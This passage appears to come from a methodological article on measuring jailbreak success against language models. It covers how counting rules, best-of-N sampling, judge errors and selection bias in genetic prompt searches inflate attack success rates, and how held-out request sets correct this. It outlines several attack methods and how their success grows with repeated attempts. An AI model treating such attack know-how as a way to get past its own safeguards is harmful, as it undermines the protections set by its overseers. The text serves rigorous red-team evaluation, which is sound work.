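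The figure also applies to only one budget. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for an older attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. GCG takes 500 steps to refine a string of characters that is added to a request. The study generated and judged one response using the final string. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings. For this attack, the study collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and used a scoring model to pick one for the judge.

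The 31% therefore estimates how often a single response succeeds, and the 89% roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 responses does. If each response has a 1% chance of success, as in the earlier example, the first rule gives a success rate of 1% and the second gives 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would count GCG as successful if any of 392 of its 500 intermediate strings worked.

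To see how much of the improvement came from the counting rule, they repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment with the same 100 requests but drew 49 responses under every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under all but the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

This can happen because the average doesn't show how success is spread across requests. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. A single response succeeds 20% of the time, and sampling 49 responses per request still breaks only 20 requests. If every request instead has a 20% chance per response, the single-response rate is the same, but 49 responses per request will break nearly all 100. Raising the temperature moved the model towards the second pattern. Many requests became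 less likely to succeed per response, but fewer had almost no chance.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the simplest possible search, which is to send the unaltered request repeatedly. An earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreaking methods had allowed each method about 50 attempts per request but gave the unaltered requests only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unaltered requests succeeded 31% of the time with one attempt and 83% with 50 attempts at a high temperature. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, give or take 4 points, and most of the others were below 60%.

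The 83% and 88% come from different judges, so the 5-point difference isn't an exact comparison. Some of the 160 requests also weren't very harmful. Of the ten about political activities, the researchers found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy if a model complied. Even so, a method that gets 50 attempts should have to beat a baseline that gets the same number without any special technique.

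Changing how many responses each attack can use can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request with one that wraps it in a fictional scenario. On one model, rewriting was 32 points ahead when it could use up to 25 responses and the fictional scenario had one. When each could use up to five, rewriting was 50 points behind. The second comparison also reduced rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

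#### Recognising success

An attacker with 392 responses has to know which one to use. If the tester's judge checks all of them and identifies a harmful one, the tester has given the attacker help that a real attacker may not have. Generation Exploitation's setup is more realistic because a separate scoring model selects a response before the judge evaluates any. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that the success rate was only modestly lower when the scoring model selected the response.

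That is some evidence that an attacker could pick out the successes, but it isn't strong. The study trained the scoring model the same way as the judge, on different examples from the same source, so the two probably make similar mistakes. A person who needs correct technical instructions might find it much harder to tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one.

Judge errors can also make two equally vulnerable models look different. If a share a of responses truly succeeds, the expected one-attempt success rate is

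TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on them, and the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

#### Predicting success with a larger budget

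A real attacker may be able to make more attempts than the tester. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method that predicts the success rate at N attempts per request from results at a smaller number of attempts, n.

SABER gives each request its own chance of success per attempt, θ, and treats attempts as independent. The chance that all N attempts on a request fail is then (1 − θ)ᴺ. Because θ varies between requests, this has to be averaged over the whole range of values. SABER assumes that θ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The number of successes in n attempts then follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution, and SABER chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. Averaging the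 chance of total failure gives

success rate at N attempts = 1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where B and Γ are the beta and gamma functions, available in any statistics package. The approximation is for large N. It implies that the share of unbroken requests shrinks as a power of the number of attempts, and shrinks faster when α is larger. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

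The version that Feng and colleagues mostly use starts from the success rate already observed at n attempts:

success rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success rate at n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose an attack has succeeded on 75% of requests within 100 attempts, and α is 0.37, the value fitted for one attack on GPT-4.1-mini. Increasing the number of attempts to 1,000 multiplies the remaining 25% by 0.1^0.37, or about 0.43. The attack would then still fail on about 11% of requests, so its predicted success rate is 89%.

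Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using all twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. For each combination they collected 10,000 attempts per request, so they knew the success rate at 1,000 attempts accurately. SABER predicted that rate from only 100 attempts per request and was off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as exact, was off by 12.04 points. It assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts can never succeed, so it misses requests that would have succeeded with more attempts.

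One of their comparisons shows why comparing attacks at a single number of attempts can mislead. The attack with α = 0.37 randomly changes letters and capitalisation in the request, while a rival attack adds a suffix written by a specially trained model. On GPT-4.1-mini with one of the judges, the fitted distributions imply single-attempt success rates of about 15% for the letter changes and 27% for the suffixes. The letter changes overtook the suffixes by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 attempts the measured rates were 93% for the letter changes and 75% for the suffixes.

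SABER tends to err on the less cautious side. Its prediction was too low in nine of the twelve combinations, and in the worst case it predicted 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. The beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. It also implies that every request will eventually succeed, which may not be true if a filter always blocks some of them. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a fixed share of requests can never succeed, so the rate levels off below 100%.

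Later work has questioned how widely the model applies. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single beta distribution couldn't describe another attack, in which many requests never succeeded in 100 attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. SABER also doesn't correct for selection among attacks. If a tester makes a prediction for each of thirty attacks and reports the highest, that prediction is likely to be too high, for the same reason as any other winning score.

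### No attack does better

The ordering proved for a single prompt covers only the configurations in the pool. An untried attack may have a higher true rate than any prompt in the pool, and higher even than the winner's inflated search score. If all 200 prompts have a true rate of 20% and the winner scores 31%, the report overstates the winner's rate by 11 points. If an untested prompt would work on 60% of requests, the same report understates the worst case by 29 points. Correcting the selection bias would make the winner's figure accurate but move it further from the worst case.

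Testers are probably most tempted to make this claim when nothing they try succeeds. Kaur works out what testers can prove from such a result, starting with a fixed set of independent prompts. If the model gives a harmful response to a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing no harmful responses in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses n = 520, the size of the widely used AdvBench collection.

| True harm rate | Chance of no harm in 520 prompts | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
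|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A clean result on 520 prompts gives a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on the harm rate, or about one prompt in 174. It is therefore good evidence against a harm rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of one in ten thousand. The limit assumes independent prompts, and many collections contain groups of near-copies. If prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones.

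The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. A model could refuse all 520 prompts and still comply with the same requests in another language or in the past tense. Kaur notes that without an assumption connecting the test prompts to those the model will receive in use, a clean result puts no limit on the harm rate in use.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The argument is about estimating a harm rate, and one failure still proves that the model can fail. Kaur compares two rates, one half the other. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. A single failure also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result favours the lower rate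 by a factor of only 1.3, while a single failure favours the higher rate by about 1.5.

An active search can provide far more evidence than a fixed list of prompts, but only if it succeeds more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. Suppose a search breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 9. If the search instead broke 85% of the safe models, a failure would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.5. If it broke 90% of both, neither success nor failure would change the odds. The success rate against unsafe models is 90% in all three cases, so Kaur concludes that an attack success rate alone can't show how informative a search is.

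A very large search budget can hide the difference between two models. Suppose one model fails on 1% of attempts and another on 5%. After 392 attempts on each, the chance of at least one failure is 98% for the first and almost 100% for the second. These figures correctly describe what the search achieves within its budget, but they barely reflect the fivefold difference in failure rate.

To measure how well a search separates safe from unsafe models, a tester can run it on a model known to have the failure. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the search's success rate on them. The success rate on safe models is harder to measure, because a tester must first establish that a model is safe. If the new model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, the rate measured on the reference model overstates the search's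 sensitivity.

The tester also has to count trials correctly. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each one after seeing the last answer, has run one trial. A genetic search that scores thousands of prompts and finds nothing is also one trial, because each generation depends on the one before. Counting those prompts as thousands of independent trials would make the clean result look far stronger than it is. A second trial requires running the whole search again, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over.

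## Whether red-team searches have the same bias

A red-team search that keeps the prompt with the highest success rate has the same bias as a wrapper, but chance can affect its score in more ways than it can affect a cross-validated accuracy. Some red-team searches also choose a separate prompt for each request, which changes what a tester has to sample again to get a fair score.

### How the parts correspond

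| Part | Wrapper selection | Red-team search |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Feature subset with a classifier | Attack prompt, often with decoding settings |
| Item | Tissue sample | Harmful request |
| Black box | Learning program | Target model |
| Result on one item | Usually the same every time | Can change from one response to the next |
| Standard of success | Class labels known in advance | A judge's verdict on each response |
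| Score | Accuracy | Attack success rate |

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a jailbreaking method as taking a model, a set of requests and a judge, and producing a set of attacks. The tester may then score the attacks with the same model, requests and judge, or with different ones. An attack can fit the quirks of any of the three, whereas the gene searches could fit only the quirks of their samples.

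The correspondence changes when the search picks a prompt for each request, because each request then has its own search with a single item. Repeated responses now correspond to the tissue samples, so n in the best-of-K formula is the number of responses per prompt, which is often one.

### Luck in the requests and the responses

A prompt can score well because the tester happened to draw requests that suit it, or because the model happened to comply on the tries that counted. Suppose the prompt's chance of success on a request is θ, which varies from request to request and averages p. If the tester draws n requests at random and collects r responses to each, the variance of the measured success rate is

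V/n + W/(nr),

where V is the variance of θ between requests and W is the average of θ(1 − θ). The first term is luck in the requests and the second is luck in the responses. V and W always add up to p(1 − p), so with one response per request the square root of the whole is the standard error used earlier.

More responses per request reduce only the second term. If a prompt works 20% of the time on average, testing it on 100 requests with one response each gives a standard error of 4 points. If the prompt has a 20% chance of working on every request, collecting 16 responses to each cuts the standard error to 1 point. If it always works on a fifth of all requests and never on the rest, the standard error stays at 4 points however many responses are collected, and only testing more requests will reduce it.

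Luck in a single response can be very large. Suppose a tester tries 300 prompts once each on one request. Fifteen of the prompts have a true rate of 50%, and the other 285 have a true rate of 1%. About 10 prompts will succeed, seven or eight from the good group and about three from the weak one. If the tester picks one of the successes at random, the chance that it comes from the good group is about 73%, so the chance that it works again is

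0.73 × 50% + 0.27 × 1% ≈ 37%.

Its search score, one success in one try, was 100%.

The search was still worth running, because a prompt picked at random from the 300 would succeed only 3.5% of the time. If the tester tries the ten successful prompts again, about four will succeed a second time, and each of those has a more than 99% chance of belonging to the good group. These prompts have now succeeded on both tries, but their true success rate is still about 50%. If the tester used the second try to select them, the tester needs further tries to measure that rate.

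### Luck in the judge

Now suppose the model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly counts 2% of responses as successes. In 300 tries, the tester should expect six false successes, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or 99.8%. A "success" from this search is therefore almost no evidence that a model is unsafe, by Kaur's argument about searches that succeed equally often against safe and unsafe models.

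Scoring a fresh response to the same prompt catches most of the judge's random errors but not its consistent ones. If the errors are random, each false success has only a 2% chance of passing again, and the chance that any of the 300 prompts passes twice is about 11%. But some harmless prompts may reliably produce responses that the judge wrongly scores as successes. These prompts will pass every time, so repeating the test will make them look like reliable attacks.

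Chouldechova and colleagues give examples of errors that judges make consistently. In one study, the judge counted responses containing only a special marker as successful attacks, and the researchers had to filter them out. In another, Claude 2.1's safe responses had a distinctive style that two different judges often mistook for compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues also suggest that attacks using strings of nonsense characters may confuse a model into giving rambling answers that judges wrongly count as successes. A search scored by such a judge can improve its score by finding prompts that produce more of these responses.

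Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, measured how often this happens. They ran five attacks against four open models on 100 harmful requests and used an automated judge to pick out apparent successes. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses the judge had passed and rated 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper gives 22% as the share rated harmless, but its counts and its description of the ratings show that the two percentages are swapped.) The labelling rule favoured the attacks, because a response counted as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work.

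The errors were large enough to change which attack looked strongest. One of the five, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request with small random spelling changes, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its judged successes that were real. They also found that human labellers did not rate responses as consistently more harmful as several of the attacks refined their prompts.

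Multiplying the whole rate by that share lowers it too much when a request has several judged successes, because only one has to be real. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) instead estimates the chance that at least one of a request's judged successes is real. This correction lowered the rates considerably in some settings, but repeated sampling still beat a single attempt. False positives often affected repeated sampling less because most successful runs contained several harmful responses. A result from a large sampling budget can therefore still be informative, but Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several judged successes per request instead of stopping at the first.

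Adding more judges helps less than expected, because judges that share weaknesses will agree on the same false successes. Schwinn and colleagues tested each judge on responses that all the other judges had got wrong, and its accuracy dropped well below its usual level, to 17% in one case. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports both how often a failure recurs in independent trials and the false-positive rate that experts find when they audit a sample. A tester needs both figures, the first mainly to check for luck in the responses and the second to check for errors by the judge.

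### A lucky prompt in a genetic search

In a genetic search, a prompt that was lucky once can keep its advantage for many generations. Suppose the search set has 20 requests and the model gives one response to each. Prompt A has a true rate of 30% but scores 50%. A prompt with that true rate has about a 5% chance of scoring at least 50%, so in a population of 20 such prompts at least one probably will. The search stores A's score, copies A into the next generation and uses it as a parent.

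One of A's children has a true rate of 40%. It has only a 13% chance of beating the stored score, which requires success on at least 11 of the 20 requests. If the search re-scored A with fresh responses, A would average 30%, and the child would beat it about 70% of the time. The children that do beat the stored score mostly do so by luck. A child with a true rate of 40% that beats 50% scores 58% on average, and its score becomes the next one to beat.

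Arnold and Beyer (2001), in *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment*, worked out the mathematics for a very simple search, which has one parent and one mutated child per generation and keeps whichever scores better. The child replaces the parent only if

child's true advantage > parent's luck − child's luck.

A parent whose score was raised by luck tends to survive, and a child whose score was lowered by luck tends to be rejected even when it is better than the parent. After enough generations, the error in the parent's score settles into a stable distribution with an average above zero, which Arnold and Beyer call "systematic overvaluation". The search then accepts fewer children and can go for long periods without progress.

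Surprisingly, they also found that the search made more progress per generation when it kept the stored scores than when it re-scored the parent every time. A high stored score blocks some good children, but also many bad ones that would have got through by luck. With re-scoring, a good parent can get an unlucky score in any generation and lose its place to a worse child.

Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, proved a stronger result for a standard test problem. The search must find a string of n ones, and a string's score is the number of ones before its first zero. Noise sometimes flips a bit just before scoring. With stored scores, the search takes time proportional to n², the same as without noise, even if noise affects a fixed share of scorings. If the search instead re-scores strings at every comparison, it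 takes impractically long unless the share of scorings affected by noise is at most about (log n)/n². Antipov and Doerr expect similar results on other standard problems, but neither proof covers prompts, where a small change in wording can have a large effect.

Hu and Tang's experiments with self-rewriting instructions give some evidence about prompts. Their loops reused the same items in every generation, so an instruction that happened to suit those items kept its advantage. Hu and Tang call the possible result "lock-in". With 16 items, when a new instruction replaced one the loop had already selected, its measured improvement was too high by 5.2 points on average. Their model, which assumes fresh items for each comparison, predicted 9.7. The difference fits the idea that a new instruction also has to overcome the current one's luck on the reused items. In one setting with three runs,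 they also drew new items in every generation, and the final instructions were no better.

Re-scoring also can't expose every kind of luck. If prompt A did well because the model happened to comply, fresh responses will lower its score. But if A did well because the 20 requests suit it, it will do well on them again, and its children may too because they share much of its wording. The same applies if the judge consistently scores A's responses too high. A tester needs new requests to detect an advantage specific to the original 20, and a better judge to detect the scoring errors.

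Luck tends to matter more as the search goes on. Kruisselbrink (2012), in *Evolution strategies for robust optimization*, explains that early candidates usually differ by much more than the noise in their scores, so the search mostly picks good ones. Later the candidates become similar while the noise stays the same, and selection eventually becomes close to random. Averaging m scorings of each candidate divides the noise by √m but requires m times as many scorings.

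The problem also affects searches that keep a varied collection of candidates instead of one winner, such as the best prompt for each category of harm. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, say that when such a search scores each candidate only once, most of its final collection is candidates that scored well by luck and are worse than they look. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls this an "illusory archive" and remedies it by re-scoring every candidate several times and building a corrected archive from the averages.

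*Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) does the same with re-scorings that the search can't use, and reports how much the scores fall. A search can then keep its stored scores if they help it, but they aren't reported as the final result. A small bias remains if the tester picks the candidate with the highest average in the corrected archive and reports that same average.

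### Which draws must be fresh

What a tester has to draw again depends on what the search chose and what the reported number is meant to predict.

| Design | Draw afresh | May stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt searched for each request | Responses to the chosen prompts | The requests, unless the tester tuned the search on them |
| One prompt for all requests | Requests, and the responses to them | The chosen prompt |
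| Best of several methods | Requests, responses and the random seed of the winning method | The method and its budget |

In all three designs, someone also has to check the judge's verdicts, because a consistent judge error survives every other kind of fresh draw.

#### A prompt for each request

Suppose a search finds a working prompt for 90 of 100 requests. To learn how reliably those prompts work, the tester freezes them and collects new responses. If each prompt came from a search like the 300-prompt example, about 37% of the 90 would succeed on the next try, or about 33% of all 100 requests. The 90% can still be a correct estimate of success within the search budget. The tester doesn't need new requests to measure the frozen prompts, because nobody would use a prompt made for one request on another.

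Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, used separate responses for this purpose. They compared nine fixed attacks on 100 harmful requests and chose the strongest for each request. For each request-attack pair, they fixed the first word or word fragment of the response in 100 different ways and had the model complete each opening 100 times.

They then divided the completions of each opening at random into three groups:

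- 16 for choosing the attack
- 16 for setting up a defence that they also wanted to test
- all the remaining valid ones, up to 68, for measuring the chosen attack.

No completion was in more than one group, so an attack that won through lucky completions was then measured on different ones. Zhou and Wang repeated the random division 20 times, which makes the result depend less on any one split. They averaged the held-out results when several attacks tied for first place.

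The study also includes a prompt search. The researchers froze the final prompt for each request and measured it on newly generated responses. They write that the scores from the search "cannot substitute for independent validation".

The design removes luck in the responses but not in the requests or the judging, because all three groups used the same requests and one language model judged everything. Zhou and Wang acknowledge that their selection "does not test unseen-behavior generalization", meaning it can't show how well the chosen attacks would work on other requests.

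#### One prompt for all requests

If one prompt is supposed to work on any harmful request, the requests used in the search are only a sample, and the prompt may have scored highest because it suits that sample. Collecting new responses to the same requests would not remove this bias, so the tester needs new requests of the same kind. One response to each is enough for an unbiased estimate, because responses to new requests are also new.

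#### The best of several methods or seeds

A tester may report the strongest of several attack methods, or the strongest of several runs of one method with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. Each complete run then counts as one configuration. A method might score highest because the requests suited it, because its prompts got lucky responses, or because the run happened to find an unusually good prompt. To estimate how well the method will do next time, the tester has to run it again from the start with a new seed and score the result on requests that didn't influence the choice.

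If the tester only wants to know how good the prompt from the best run is, no new run is necessary. The prompt can be tested like any other winner, on fresh responses if it is for one request or on fresh requests if it is for all of them.

Reporting the best of several seeds can also change which method looks better. Suppose method A always finds a prompt with a true rate of 50%, while the true rates of method B's prompts average 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. With one seed, A is usually better. With forty, B's best prompt has an average true rate of about 62%. B's lead is real for an attacker who can make forty runs and recognise the best prompt, but it is a poor guide to how the methods compare on a single run.

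Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, found such a reversal in searches that use language models to write programs. They compared three search strategies on five optimisation tasks over many combinations of seeds and iterations. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one seed was the best with forty. A fair repeat of a published result that was the best of forty runs therefore needs another forty runs and the same rule for picking the winner.

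### Gaps that studies have measured

The clearest recent measurements come from ordinary benchmarks. Hu and Tang tested GEPA, which uses an evolutionary search to improve a language model's instructions. GEPA scores each candidate once on a validation set and returns the one with the highest score. Hu and Tang compared the improvement in validation score with the improvement on 600 held-out items of the same kind. With 16 validation items, the averages over five runs were as follows.

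| Task | Improvement on the validation set | Improvement on held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions (TREC) | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Classifying bank customers' messages (Banking77) | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 validation items, the two figures differed by at most 3 points. That search also tried far fewer candidates within the same budget, so the searches differed in more than the size of the validation set. But when Hu and Tang ran the search for longer, the gap with 16 items remained large. On TREC, it was 26.5 points with 16 items, while with 256 items the validation score slightly understated the improvement.

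Hu and Tang also compared the gaps with a version of the best-of-K calculation that allows for real differences between candidates. Where the gap was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted size. They note that GEPA had already used the validation set to decide which candidates to develop further, so the final candidates weren't independent draws. This is some of the first direct evidence that an evolutionary search over prompts can be more biased than expected from its number of candidates.

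McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, ran a genetic search over small programs that combine several language models to write code. The search scored each generation's 20 candidates once on the same 25 programming problems. The problems changed each generation, so survivors got new scores. In one search, the best score was 22 out of 25, or 88%, but the winner averaged 57% over five runs on all 164 problems. In another search, the best score was 84% and the winner averaged 60%.

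For 20 equally good candidates with a true rate of 60%, the best-of-K formula predicts a bias of about 18 points on 25 problems. The observed gaps were 24 and 31 points, but they cover several generations, and the problems in the first run weren't balanced for difficulty. The full set of 164 also included problems from the search. Still, the results show that re-scoring survivors doesn't make the last winning score unbiased, because the winner is still the best of its own generation. The run with the lower search score also produced the candidate with the slightly higher average.

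McAndrews also compares single runs on the full benchmark with five-run averages. The single-run figures were 5% to 7% higher, which McAndrews attributes to the selection of "lucky genomes". Selection can't be the whole explanation, because one of the four configurations was a plain language model that the genetic search had not selected, and its score fell by about as much as the other three.

None of these gaps comes from red-teaming. Schwinn and colleagues measured judge error. Zhou and Wang kept the responses used for selection separate from the held-out ones but did not report how much higher the selection scores were. None of the red-team studies described so far separates selection bias from the effect of a change in the kind of request. That would require a score on new requests of the same kind as those in the search.

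The best-of-K formula should still apply when a single attack prompt is used for all requests, because the formula depends only on how scores vary. The size of the bias in real red-team searches is harder to predict, because nobody knows how strongly the scores of related attack prompts are correlated, or how much of the luck in one prompt's score carries over to the scores of prompts derived from it.

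### When the bias is negligible

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of selection bias in randomised experiments, found the same pattern in simulations as in the coin example. The bias was largest in small samples and when the top results were nearly tied. When there was a clear winner, the uncorrected score was often more accurate overall than a corrected one, because the corrections added noise.

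For a red-team search, the selection bias is negligible if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The tester chose the prompt before scoring it on these requests, and would have reported the result whatever it was.
- The search compared few prompts on many requests. With five equally good prompts, 1,000 requests, a true rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.5 between scores, the bias is about 1 point.
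- The winner is so far ahead that luck can't plausibly have decided the choice, and its own score comes from enough requests or responses to be precise.
- The claim covers only the requests in the test, the model gives the same response every time, and people have checked the successes. The score is then a complete count, with no luck left in it.
- The claim is only that a failure exists or that the search succeeds within its budget, and the successes are real.

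A low success rate can make the bias look negligible when it isn't. Suppose 200 prompts all have a true success rate of 1%, and a tester scores each one independently on 100 requests. The highest score will be about 4.6% on average. The bias is less than 4 percentage points, but the reported rate is more than four times the true one. For a model that rarely fails, a tester should look at the ratio between the two rates as well as the difference.

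## Setting data aside before the search starts

A tester may search for one prompt that should work on many harmful requests. To avoid selection bias, the tester can set some of the requests aside before the search starts and score only the winning prompt on them. The same steps work for a benchmark, with tasks in place of requests.

1. Write down the claim, including the rule for counting attempts.
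2. Put related requests into groups.
3. Assign whole groups at random to the search set or the report set.
4. Freeze the search program, its budget and its stopping rule.
5. Run the search on the search set only.
6. Freeze the winning prompt, along with its decoding settings and the version of the model.
7. Score the winner once on the report set with fresh responses, and have a second judge or a person check the verdicts.

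Government testers give similar advice for capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to find out how well a model can perform. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026), which tells evaluators to make these adjustments on different data from those used for the final result. It calls failing to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. The document excludes red-teaming, but the statistical reason for the rule is the same there.

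The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends setting a baseline, running a pilot study and preventing data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the search. It also cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. A tester who searches too little can therefore badly underestimate a model. Held-out data lets testers search hard without inflating the result. According to *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used this design for red-teaming in 2025, developing attacks on one set of tasks and then scoring them on another.

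### Choosing what to hold out

The tester settles the claim first because it determines what must be new in the report set. The Canadian government page *What information should AI evaluators share?* distinguishes performance in a single trial from performance when users ask the same question in hundreds of ways. A tester who chooses between these after seeing the results has added another search, over ways to count the results.

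A random split by group is enough to support a claim that a prompt works on new requests of the same kinds. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a study of a safety patch for fine-tuned models, used a simpler version of this design. It split each benchmark's prompts about 60:40, fitted the patch on the larger part and scored it on the smaller one. No prompt was in both parts, but both parts came from the same benchmarks, so the study describes its results as generalisation within those benchmarks, not as transfer to a different kind of prompt.

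To claim that a prompt works on kinds of harm it was never tuned on, the tester has to hold out whole categories. The search might use requests about fraud, malware and harassment, while the tester keeps all requests about weapons for scoring. A separate report set of new requests from the searched categories helps explain any fall in the score. Suppose the winning prompt scores 58% on the search set, 50% on the report set and 35% on the held-out category. The first fall of 8 points estimates the selection bias, and the further fall of 15 points estimates the effect of changing the kind of request. A single held-out category can't show how the prompt would do on new categories in general, however many requests the category contains.

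The tester needs to hold out a model version when the claim extends to models that the search didn't attack, such as the developer's next release. A search can fit the quirks of one version, and testing that version with new requests won't reveal this. If the claim covers only the version under attack, the tester should use that version for both the search and the final scoring, which can be difficult with a hosted model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, so a change of provider between the two stages could look like selection bias.

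### Keeping related requests together

Many collections contain the same request in several wordings. If a split puts some of these wordings in the search set and others in the report set, the report set is only partly new. Suppose a collection has 100 underlying requests in five wordings each, for 500 in total. If a random split puts 300 wordings in the search set and 200 in the report set without keeping wordings of the same request together, about 97% of those in the report set will have at least one other wording in the search set.

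This does more harm the more similarly the wordings behave. In the worst case, a prompt works on either all five wordings of a request or none. About 70% of the luck in the winner's search score would then carry over to its held-out score. If selection had raised the search score by 10 points, the held-out score would be about 7 points too high, even though the search never used any of the report requests.

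A group should include paraphrases, translations and versions that differ only in a name or a quantity. If request A resembles B and B resembles C, all three belong together. Public collections often borrow from one another, so a tester who combines several should check for copies across all of them. Text-matching software can find likely groups, but a person should read the doubtful cases, because requests for different things can share most of their words. The tester can then draw groups separately within each harm category, so that both sets have roughly the same mix of categories.

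### How large the report set should be

If the prompt is frozen and the requests are unrelated, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of report requests.

| Report requests | Margin at a rate of 40% | Margin at a rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.6 points | ±8.3 points |
| 100 | ±9.6 points | ±5.9 points |
| 200 | ±6.8 points | ±4.2 points |
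| 500 | ±4.3 points | ±2.6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | ±1.9 points |

With 200 requests and a rate near 40%, the margin is about 7 points. Halving it takes four times as many requests. The formula is unreliable for rates close to zero, where an exact interval is better. For example, if the winner succeeds on none of 200 requests, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its rate is about 1.5%.

These margins assume that every request counts as a separate item. If requests come in groups of m and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent requests that would give the same precision is

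n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If 200 requests fall into 40 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they are equivalent to about 67 independent requests, and the margin of error at a rate of 40% grows from 7 points to 12.

Five responses to each of 40 requests don't count as 200 independent items, because extra responses don't reduce the chance variation in which requests were chosen. At a rate of 40%, the margin of error can stay as wide as 15 points however many responses the tester collects per request. The tester can avoid overstating the precision by averaging the results within each group of related requests, or within each request if the requests are unrelated, and calculating the standard error from those averages.

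The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five items for manual experiments, 70–80% of the data for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size usually matters more. In a collection of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the suggested share would leave 104 to 156 prompts for the final evaluation, giving a margin of error of 8 to 9 percentage points if the measured rate is 40%. A tester who needs a margin of 7 points must set aside 200 prompts, which is more than the suggested share.

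A larger report set leaves fewer requests for the search, which may then find a weaker prompt. If the collection has only 100 requests, a 25-request report set would have a margin of error of about 19 points. Writing more requests is often the best solution, and it can cost less than a long search.

### Running the search and scoring the winner

Freezing the search means fixing everything that can affect which prompt wins, including the starting prompts, the model that writes the mutations, the judge, the population size, the budget and the tie-breaking rule. The search may stop when its score on the search set stops improving, because that rule uses no other data. If the tester checks the report set every few generations and stops when the score looks high, the report set has become part of the search.

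Some searches use a separate validation set to choose among finalists. Because that choice is part of the search, the tester needs a third set of requests for the reported score. The person running the search shouldn't read the requests in this third set until the search is over, and neither the requests nor any notes about them should go into the instructions for the model that writes new prompts.

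When the search ends, the tester should choose one winner by its search score and leave it unchanged. Testing ten finalists on the report set and reporting only the best score would bring the bias back. If all ten had a true rate of 40% and their scores were independent, the best score would average about 5 points too high on 200 requests. Reporting all ten scores would also avoid this bias. The tester can also score a baseline chosen in advance, such as the unaltered requests with the same number of attempts.

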